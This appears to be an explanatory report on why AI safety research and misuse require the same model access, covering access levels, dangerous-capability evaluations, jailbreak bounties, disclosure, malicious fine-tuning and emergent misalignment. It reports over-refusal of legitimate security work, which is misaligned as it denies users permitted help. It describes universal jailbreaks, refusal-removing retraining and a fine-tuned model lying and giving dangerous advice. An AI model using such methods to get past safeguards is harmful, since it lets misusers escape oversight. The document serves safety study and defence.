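# Why AI safety research and misuse need the same model access, and what controls based on purpose can add

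## What deep access is and why researchers and misusers both want it

Companies that sell access to large AI models add safeguards, such as training a model to decline certain requests and filters that block others. Deep access is any access beyond what an ordinary user of the released product gets. It can mean a version of the model without its safeguards, permission to retrain it, a view of the numbers inside it, or a full copy. Researchers who test models for danger ask for deep access because the safeguards hide much of what they want to measure, and people who plan to do harm with a model want it because the safeguards hinder them.

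Suppose two people ask the same model to find a security flaw in the same server software and then to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. The developer has switched off the cyber classifiers, programs that would normally block such requests, for both of them. One works for a firm that the software's owner hired to attack it, while the other has nobody's permission. Their requests and the model's answers can be word-for-word the same. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, classifies exploit development as "high-risk dual use", since security professionals do it every day and its legitimacy depends on who they are and who authorised them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise allows users to look for or exploit flaws in a system only with its owner's authorisation.

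A filter with access only to the request can't verify that the user has permission, so AI developers block broadly. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says that its general models block most cyber work, though security professionals it has vetted can apply for looser limits. A German trade-press article, KIberblick's *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (2026), describes a developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to check their own project for simple security holes. Claude Code found one that could be fixed with a single line, and then the safeguards stopped the job. The developer finished with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. This is one person's experience, and the developer didn't specify which Claude model was involved.

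### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as tokens (a short common word is usually one token, a longer word several) and produces a score for every token that could come next. Software turns those scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

The weights are the learned numbers in that calculation. Training sets them by repeatedly working out which way a small change to each weight would move the model's error, then adjusting all the weights slightly to reduce it. Those directions of change are called gradients. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes for a particular input, so unlike the weights, they differ from prompt to prompt. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own hardware and change it.

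Refusal training is a safeguard whose effects are in the model's weights. Classifiers are separate programs on the developer's servers that read requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Monitoring and account checks also run on those servers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the word "system" for the model together with its filters, interface and tools. Someone who copies only the weights gets a model with refusal training but without the classifiers.

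A jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, alters neither. Its effect ends with the session, as Hurel and colleagues explain. Changing the weights, by contrast, affects every later user of that copy.

### From querying to holding the weights

The report by Hurel and colleagues comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, which consulted 39 experts with Google's support. It deals only with closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. For outside testers it uses three access levels, which it takes over from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*:

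- AL1, black-box access: the tester sends prompts, sees outputs and gets basic documentation.
- AL2, grey-box access: the tester also gets partial access, such as token probabilities or fine-tuning, and fuller documentation.
- AL3, white-box access: the tester gets the weights, activations, gradients and training data, along with the developer's internal findings.

Plain querying is the shallowest kind of access. Anyone with an account can do it, and a programming interface lets a researcher send thousands of prompts automatically. A misuser with an account can automate jailbreak attempts in the same way. Querying is enough for many evaluations. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) found, from a literature review and interviews with researchers, that most evaluation work studied models' behaviour from outside, though the interviewed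 researchers doubted that this would be enough for future models.

The next kind of access is querying with the safeguards removed. Charnock and colleagues list two such options under black-box access (AL1): a "helpful-only" model, which never went through harmlessness training, and a switch that turns the classifiers off. Both count as black-box because the tester still sees only outputs. The level measures how far someone can see into a model, not whether its safeguards are on. An unmitigated model at AL1 is probably more useful to a criminal than token probabilities at AL2, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. RUSI's scheme has no separate entry for a ready-made helpful-only model, and counts changing the safety controls as write access to the internals, at AL2 or AL3. OpenAI has described tests in which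 the UK's AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's models with the cyber classifiers disabled, to measure underlying capability.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behaviour. At AL2, the user supplies examples through the developer's interface and gets back an altered model without seeing its weights. Charnock and colleagues raise the classification to white-box access if the user can also choose the loss function, the formula that scores how wrong each answer is. Evaluators fine-tune models to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting does not reveal. Criminals also have uses for fine-tuning. The seller of WormGPT, a 2023 tool for phishing and malware, claimed to have made it by fine-tuning an open-weight model, GPT-J, on malware data.

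Token probabilities, also available at AL2, save testers effort. A tester who can see that a bad continuation has a 1 per cent chance does not need to sample hundreds of answers to find it. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, which its developer may want to keep from competitors.

Reading a model's internals counts as AL2 access if the tester sees a few activations, and AL3 if the tester sees all of them plus the gradients. Researchers search the internals for patterns associated with lying or honesty, and for abilities that never appear in the outputs. The same access helps attackers target the model's safeguards.

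Holding the weights is the last step, and it isn't quite the same as AL3. A developer can let a tester work on the internals through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, which Charnock and colleagues recommend to reduce the risk. A tester with a copy of the weights can query, fine-tune and inspect the model without that interface. Nobody else sees what the tester does, and the developer can't take the copy back. Anyone can already get such a copy of an open-weight model, but without the training data and internal documents that AL3 includes.

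### Four kinds of research

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Red teams can start with the same access users have, but they can find weaknesses that querying misses by examining the system's internals.

Jailbreak research studies why some inputs get past a model's safeguards, how widely those inputs work, and what would stop them. The safeguards have to be on for this research, so an ordinary account can be enough, although Anthropic's policy forbids trying to bypass them without its prior authorisation.

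Interpretability is research into how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. Bucknall and Trager found that it is among the fields that need the most access, often requiring researchers to both inspect and modify the model's internals.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how much a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. It usually requires a version of the model without safety mitigations, because evaluators learn little about what a model can do when it refuses.

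| Activity | Access it needs | What the researcher does with it | What a misuser would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Querying the product (AL1); fine-tuning or internals for stronger attacks (AL2–AL3) | Finds weaknesses and reports them | Find the same weaknesses and use or sell them |
| Jailbreak research | Querying with safeguards on (AL1); sometimes the classifiers' own responses (AL2) | Measures how often and how broadly an attack works | Get past the safeguards, then make the request that matters |
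| Interpretability | Reading and changing activations and weights (mostly AL3) | Traces a behaviour to its internal cause | Weaken the safeguards from inside, or copy the weights |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Querying an unmitigated model (AL1 in depth); often fine-tuning (AL2) | Scores the model on harmful tasks | Carry out the harmful tasks |

### Same interface, same operation, same product

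The claim that safety research and misuse need "the same" access can mean that they need the same interface, perform the same operation, or end up with the same product. People often confuse these three claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

An interpretability researcher and a malware seller may download the same open weights and do different things with them. The researcher records activations while the model answers test questions, and the seller retrains the model and then uses it. If a developer hosted the model for both of them, the developer could in principle tell them apart by what they did.

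A dangerous-capability evaluation is harder to tell apart from misuse in this way. An evaluator who runs an unmitigated model against a practice target does what an attacker would do, with the same sort of prompts and tools. But the evaluator wants a score, and any exploit the model writes is a by-product that the evaluator can delete or lock up. Such by-products need to be kept secure. Charnock and colleagues warn that fine-tuning datasets and records of how testers got past the safeguards could aid misuse if they leaked.

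The two people working on the server software also end up with the same product, a working exploit, though the one with permission may not have needed one. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) took 430 vulnerable programs, some from real software and some from hacking competitions, and split the work on each into explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept that shows it is real, and writing an exploit. One of their examples is a 2016 flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The explanation identifies a function whose poor error handling can let data end up outside its proper place in memory. The proof of concept makes PHP crash under a memory checker. A public exploit for the same flaw opens a remote command line on the server.

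A defender often needs only to show a crash, but a "proof of concept" can be anything from a harmless crash to something that a trivial substitution would turn into an attack. Three security experts therefore scored each proof of concept from 1 to 4, with higher scores where less work remained before misuse. Saebo and colleagues treat 1 and 2 as safe and 3 and 4 as risky. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5 per cent of the time, but agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4 per cent of the time.

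The team then checked the scale by asking two AI models to build exploits with and without a finished proof of concept. At level 4, the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27 tasks, and the other's from 21 to 26. At level 3, the first model went from 14 to 17 out of 24, and the second from 11 to 18. Nine of the level 1 tasks, which the team added for this experiment, yielded no exploit. This is decent evidence that the product makes a difference, at least at the top of the scale. It's less clear that withholding the product stops anyone, because the models built exploits for about half or more of the level 3 and 4 tasks without it. Much of the gain was in speed, as the models used far fewer tokens when they had the proof of concept.

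Current safeguards don't distinguish safe requests from risky ones well. Of the seven closed models in the study, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything, and they succeeded on 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests whose results the team could check. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, was responding to a break-in in July 2026, leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight ones.

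The three claims leave a developer with different options. If researchers and misusers share only an interface, the developer can monitor what they do with it. If they also perform the same operation, the developer can still control what leaves the test environment. If the product is the same too, the developer can distinguish them only by who they are and what they intend to do with it. The following sections test each claim against the kinds of access described here.

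### Stealing a model and misusing it

People also confuse misuse with theft. RUSI defines model theft as an adversary acquiring a working copy of a model, either by taking the weights or by distillation, which means querying the model on a huge scale and training another one on the answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled its models. It alleged that DeepSeek had abused OpenAI's ordinary interface, not that it had broken in. RUSI uses "weaponisation" to mean using a model's abilities to cause real-world harm. Its example is a criminal who, without needing the weights, used Claude Code to automate reconnaissance, password theft and network intrusion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations.

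*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts intentional misuse in a separate risk category from information security, which includes model theft. Anthropic's policy has separate clauses against unauthorised jailbreaking and against training AI models on Claude's outputs.

The distinction between theft and misuse matters because a control against one may do nothing about the other. Sealed hardware and a ban on exporting files protect the weights, but they would not have hindered the criminal who used Claude Code. A classifier that looks for exploit requests is unlikely to flag someone who is distilling a model by asking it a million algebra questions. Theft can lead to misuse, since a thief can retrain the stolen copy and run it without the developer's classifiers. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved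 outside researchers, and the complete weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. RUSI classes that as accidental exposure.

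## Testing a model with its safeguards off or under attack

When a model refuses a task in a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluator learns that the safeguards worked on that request, but not whether the model could have done the task. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and solves eight of the other ten, for a score of 8 per cent. Without the refusals, it might solve 80 tasks, or only 15 if the ones it refused were much harder, and the evaluator can't tell which from the score.

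Evaluators therefore ask for an unmitigated model, one without those safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how fast customers can send requests may keep an evaluator from running enough trials for a statistically sound result. They also want evaluators to see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because this can help distinguish a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real failure.

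An evaluator could jailbreak the released model instead, but jailbreaks can make a model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. Both attacks were of a kind that had beaten Anthropic's classifiers. An evaluator who relied on the second would have measured less than half of the model's normal accuracy. This loss may be going away, since newer research cited in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappears as models become more capable. An evaluator can check for the loss on harmless questions, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but then has to assume that it is the same on dangerous ones.

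Even with its refusals removed, a model does badly if the evaluator gives it a poor prompt, no tools or only one try. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model's best performance. It includes writing better prompts, building software that lets the model run commands and react to the results, and sometimes retraining the model to measure how much harm it could do in the worst case.

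Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers had reported using flexible limits on computation in cyber tests and allowing five attempts when scoring tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

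### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The testers gave the model network access and explicitly told it to attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI doesn't say whether Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards, which matters because any refusals would have lowered the scores.

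AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. At the two hardest levels, the model had five runs at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per run. It succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each challenge tests only one skill, so AISI also built simulated networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker has to chain many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, using up to 100 million tokens in each. It was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. Claude Opus 4.6,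 the next best model, averaged 16. On another range, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial plant, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about the model's skill with industrial systems.

AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. It drew no stronger conclusion because the test was easier than a real attack. The simulated network had no human defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. But the token budget may have made the score too low, because performance was still improving when the budget ran out.

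Ten attempts is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 11 and 60 per cent. When AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and some of that rise could be luck. But the newer version also finished "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can change the estimate as much as a new release can.

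### Reporting results before and after safeguards

A test like AISI's measures a model's ability, but a customer or regulator also needs to know how well the safeguards contain that ability. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that developers should publish both results. The "pre-mitigation" result shows what an attacker would gain by jailbreaking the model, retraining it or stealing an unprotected copy. The "post-mitigation" result shows how often the model refuses dangerous requests, including when someone attacks the safeguards.

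When FAR.AI surveyed the models of early 2025, it found developers' practice uneven. OpenAI had published results for its o1 model both with safeguards off and with safeguards under attack. Anthropic had published results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without defining the term, but nothing on how the finished safeguards performed. Google had published results on Gemini 1.5's finished safeguards but none for a low-refusal version. FAR.AI found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

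FAR.AI then tried the two measurements on four models. It had no versions without safeguards, so it estimated what each model knew by asking chemistry questions that are relevant to weapons but too harmless to set off the filters. Next, it rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
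|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Tests should report both how much a model knows and how often it complies with dangerous requests, because either figure alone can hide a risk. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro look about equally safe on compliance, but o1 knows more chemistry, so it would be more useful to a thief who stole the weights and trained the refusals away. GPT-4o matched o1 on knowledge but complied with half of the dangerous requests. FAR.AI calls this a proof of concept and admits that its cut-offs for "too capable" and "too compliant" were arbitrary. Answering exam questions is also far from making a weapon. But the argument for reporting both figures doesn't depend on these particular results.

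A published ranking of what models can do with their safeguards off could show criminals which model is most worth breaking. FAR.AI's minimum demand would reveal less, because a company would disclose only whether its model had crossed a danger threshold that the company set in advance. FAR.AI also wants government institutes to test models with their safeguards off, under strict security, because otherwise nobody outside the company can check its figures.

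### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

In the European Union, some developers have promised evaluators this kind of access. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) has a safety and security chapter that companies can sign. The European Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signatories to the Code must test for dangerous capabilities with elicitation at least as good as that of the misusers they are worried about. They must also test their safeguards under attack, so the Code covers both things FAR.AI asks companies to measure. They must give evaluators "adequate" access, including to the version of the model "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The Code's example is a helpful-only model, "if it exists", so a company that never made one apparently doesn't have to. Signatories must also provide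 enough staff to check the results for refusals that wrongly lowered the score.

Outside evaluators get the same terms as the company's own. A signatory must use them unless the model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, good information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement.

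The Code requires access to activations, gradients and unmitigated versions only "as appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the phrase. They propose that black-box access, which in their scheme can include a helpful-only model, matches what the Code calls best practice, and that full access to the internals matches its "more innovative" methods. A company could accept that reading and still give outsiders no access to the model's internals.

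The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or rerun those that failed. A longer period also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model, leaving the evaluators with results for a version that nobody will use. AISI's two sets of results for Mythos Preview show how much such changes can affect an evaluation.

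The Code also bars signatories from storing or analysing what outside evaluators type, or what the model answers, without the evaluators' express permission. This helps prevent a developer from training its next model on the test questions. But it may leave the developer unable to check whether evaluators are using its least protected model for research or misuse, in which case it has to rely on having chosen them well.

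In dangerous-capability evaluation, researchers and misusers need the same interface and perform the same operation. The Code even requires this similarity, because evaluators must match the skill of likely attackers. How useful the output would be to a misuser depends on the subject. A criminal gains nothing from controlling a simulated company network, although the techniques in the testers' records might transfer to a real target. In a chemistry or biology test, the evaluator grades a written answer that a misuser could follow.

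### Attacking the safeguards

When red-teamers or jailbreak researchers get past a model's safeguards, the input they used will work for anyone else who has it until the developer changes the model or its safeguards.

Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, paid outsiders to attack several generations of the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these classifiers on artificial examples based on written rules about what to block. The rules in this test concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each participant had eight forbidden questions and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them.

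Language models scored each answer by listing the points that a harmful answer to the question would contain and checking which ones it covered. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards, so even this test of safeguards needed such a model for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

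| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Methods that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: checks questions and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Checks each answer together with its question | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two stages: a cheap check, then a stronger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
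| Production version: also reads the model's activations | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, averaging more than 100 attempts an hour, which suggests that they automated much of the work. The one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. In a month-long background trial on real traffic, which did not affect customers, this version flagged 0.05 per cent of requests for refusal.

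The production version has the lowest rate in the table, but the evidence that it is the strongest is weaker than it looks. Participants found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, when the previous generation's rate would lead us to expect between three and four. If such finds come at random, a system no better than the previous generation would yield one or fewer about one time in nine. The evidence that the production version is stronger than the two-stage version is even weaker, because at that version's rate we would expect fewer than two. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments between some of the rounds.

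Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but this result needs the same caution, because a bounty measures what its participants could do for the money in the time they had. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find one, with considerable effort and automated tools.

Some of the most productive testers have been governments. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the company gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They received early versions of the classifiers, and models with every degree of protection from none to full, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then work up to harder ones. Anthropic also showed them how the safeguards fitted together,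 which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests it meant to block. Ordinary users learn only that a request failed, but these testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, and so could tell whether a change had brought a request closer to succeeding.

With this access, the government teams found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. The teams also built software that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic gives no hours or counts, so nobody can compare these results with the bounty's or work out how much the extra access contributed. It does say that deeper access allowed more sophisticated discoveries, and it had little reason to exaggerate how thoroughly others had broken its defences. OpenAI reports in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem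 that protects us all* (2026) that it also gave both institutes a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, so that they could test its safeguards as well as its abilities.

Much less access can be enough when the safeguards are weak. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested four leading models from the outside. Software randomly combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The team tried the attacks on up to 360 harmful requests in five areas, including biology and cyberattacks, and called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one area.

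The random attacks included 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's attacks included 385 and 231, respectively. Neither set contained any for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding one by random search at about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They did not test adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers and are often more powerful, so the results show only that Claude and GPT withstood common, fixed attacks. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

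A model can also pass this sort of test and still have a damaging weakness. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed the government had learned of a jailbreak. Testers had by then spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the method it saw was narrower and had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Fable 5 returned after about two weeks with a new filter, which also rejects more harmless programming tasks from legitimate users, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

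### Reporting a jailbreak

Because others can use a successful finding straight away, researchers have to decide whom to tell, when, and how much. Timm and colleagues sent their full report to the AI companies before publishing, so that the companies could correct mistakes and improve their defences. They also gave the affected companies complete records of the harmful answers. The public version includes the counts, costs and scoring method, but leaves out details that would help someone repeat the attacks. Governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers can request the full version through a form that requires their name, organisation and intended use. This is a small example of a purpose-based control, since access depends on who the reader is and what they want the report for.

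The other common precaution is to delay disclosure, which gives the developer time to fix a weakness before anyone else learns of it. Cunningham and colleagues described two types of attack on the previous generation of classifiers in the same paper that introduced the replacement. When Anthropic published its account of the government tests, it had patched some of the weaknesses but was still using the most recent jailbreak to improve its defences. It revealed little more about that jailbreak than its existence.

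Withholding details prevents other scientists from repeating the experiment. Readers of the public leaderboard can't test the 63 attacks on Grok 4.5 themselves, and if a company that did badly disputed its result, no outsider could settle the matter. Timm and colleagues reduce this problem by publishing the error rates of their automated scoring, which helps readers interpret the results but doesn't let them replicate the experiment. Compared with human judgements on 600 attempts, the scoring wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failures as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. If the scoring missed successes at the same rate for every attack, one that really worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent, below the 75 per cent threshold.

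Full publication wouldn't fully solve the problem. Once the developer has fixed a jailbreak, it no longer works on the current model, so anyone who wants to confirm the original finding needs the old model. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after its developer has replaced it. That would also be deep access, and the model would have a known vulnerability.

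It's also uncertain how much protection withholding the details provides. Most of the building blocks in the FAR.AI test came from public sources, so a capable attacker could assemble something similar. But the $58 estimate is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and anyone else would first have to build it. Withholding the details therefore mainly delays attackers, which helps most if the developer uses the time to fix the model. Giving the full version to vetted researchers seems better than publishing it or withholding it from everyone, provided that some of them are independent of both FAR.AI and the companies and rerun the tests.

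A jailbreak researcher and a criminal can open the same kind of account, send the same inputs and come away with the same working attack. They differ in whether they had permission and in what they do with the result. A bounty programme or a government agreement gives researchers permission in advance. Other researchers can offer the developer only their own account of their intentions, unless the developer offers a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue people who do such work in good faith.

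## Fine-tuning a model and reading its internals

An evaluator who can only query an unmitigated model has to test it as the developer made it. Fine-tuning lets the evaluator change the model, and access to its internals lets them look for faults that don't appear in the answers they collect.

Fine-tuning starts with a finished model and a set of examples, each with a prompt and the answer the trainer wants. The training software feeds in a prompt and finds the probability p the model gives each token of that answer. It converts p into an error, usually −ln p, which is about 2.3 if the model gave the token a 10 per cent chance and about 0.7 if it gave it 50 per cent. Then it calculates the gradient, adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error, and moves to the next example. After enough repetitions, the model tends to give that kind of answer to new prompts too. In reinforcement learning,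 another form of fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and the software makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The same procedure can train a model to behave badly, and safety researchers often use it that way. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer needs to know how dangerous other people could make the model, and the most direct way to find out is to build the dangerous version itself. Other researchers want to know how bad behaviour arises and which tests detect it, so they need a model with a fault they introduced themselves.

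### Retraining a model as an attacker would

OpenAI built dangerous versions of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical skill, suitable training data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on a free one. Developers of other open-weight models had estimated the possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which is little help when anyone can retrain the model.

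The team, all at OpenAI, first trained the model to stop refusing requests. It then refused almost no unsafe prompts and did as well as before on a benchmark of hard science questions. They next tried to make the model more skilled by training one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared these versions with o3, a stronger closed OpenAI model, using a helpful-only version of o3 for the biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also lists human experts' scores.

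| Biology test | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | Above | Below |
| Correcting errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten lab know-how | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |

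The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them, while the retrained version beat the experts. A developer that tested only the version it meant to release would have recorded a score of zero.

The hacking version gained little or nothing. It stayed three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so retraining had no refusals to remove. The original model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too soon, and training it on hacking didn't fix these problems. But gpt-oss is a 2025 model. By 2026 AISI had seen Claude Mythos Preview complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and the finding that retraining adds little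 may not hold for an open-weight model that capable.

The first part of OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss was that the retrained model was mostly weaker than o3, and o3 was below the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests and found that the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on average, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

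The weak point is how OpenAI decided that o3 was below "High". METR (2025), a review of the study's methods by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. Much of the case therefore rested on the fourth, which tested correcting published lab procedures. OpenAI had not published the scores that would count as "High". It told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or explain how it chose them.

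METR's review had its own limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones. OpenAI only partly met the sixth, a request for clear criteria for "High".

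The second part of the argument was that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the other models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models were. That bias makes the risk added by gpt-oss look larger than it was, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion that it was small. But the team acknowledged that such comparisons can miss risk that builds up gradually, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step.

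Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and using the browser, which an attacker can do for less than a million dollars. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The largest models are harder to retrain because just running them takes a lot of hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect the risk from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. They also note that anyone who retrains a model can pass it on, so only one of those attackers has to succeed.

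This research overlaps with misuse more than any other kind covered so far. OpenAI's team used the access an attacker would have, performed the same operation and ended up with the same product. They kept the retrained weights to themselves and published only a general account of the training. Without a better test, making such a model seems justified as a way to learn what a release would make possible. Few developers seem to have done this. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

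### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also make a model dangerous when nobody intends it to. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect by accident, reported it in 2025 and later published it in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The retrained model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model acts against what its developers and users want.

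The test for misalignment used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and another model graded the answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that about 20 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and about 50 per cent of the newer GPT-4.1's.

To find out whether the insecure code was responsible or whether any training on code would have had the same effect, Betley's team trained two sets of control models (described in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They trained one set on answers containing secure code and the other on answers containing the same insecure code as before, except that the user now asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither set became broadly misaligned.

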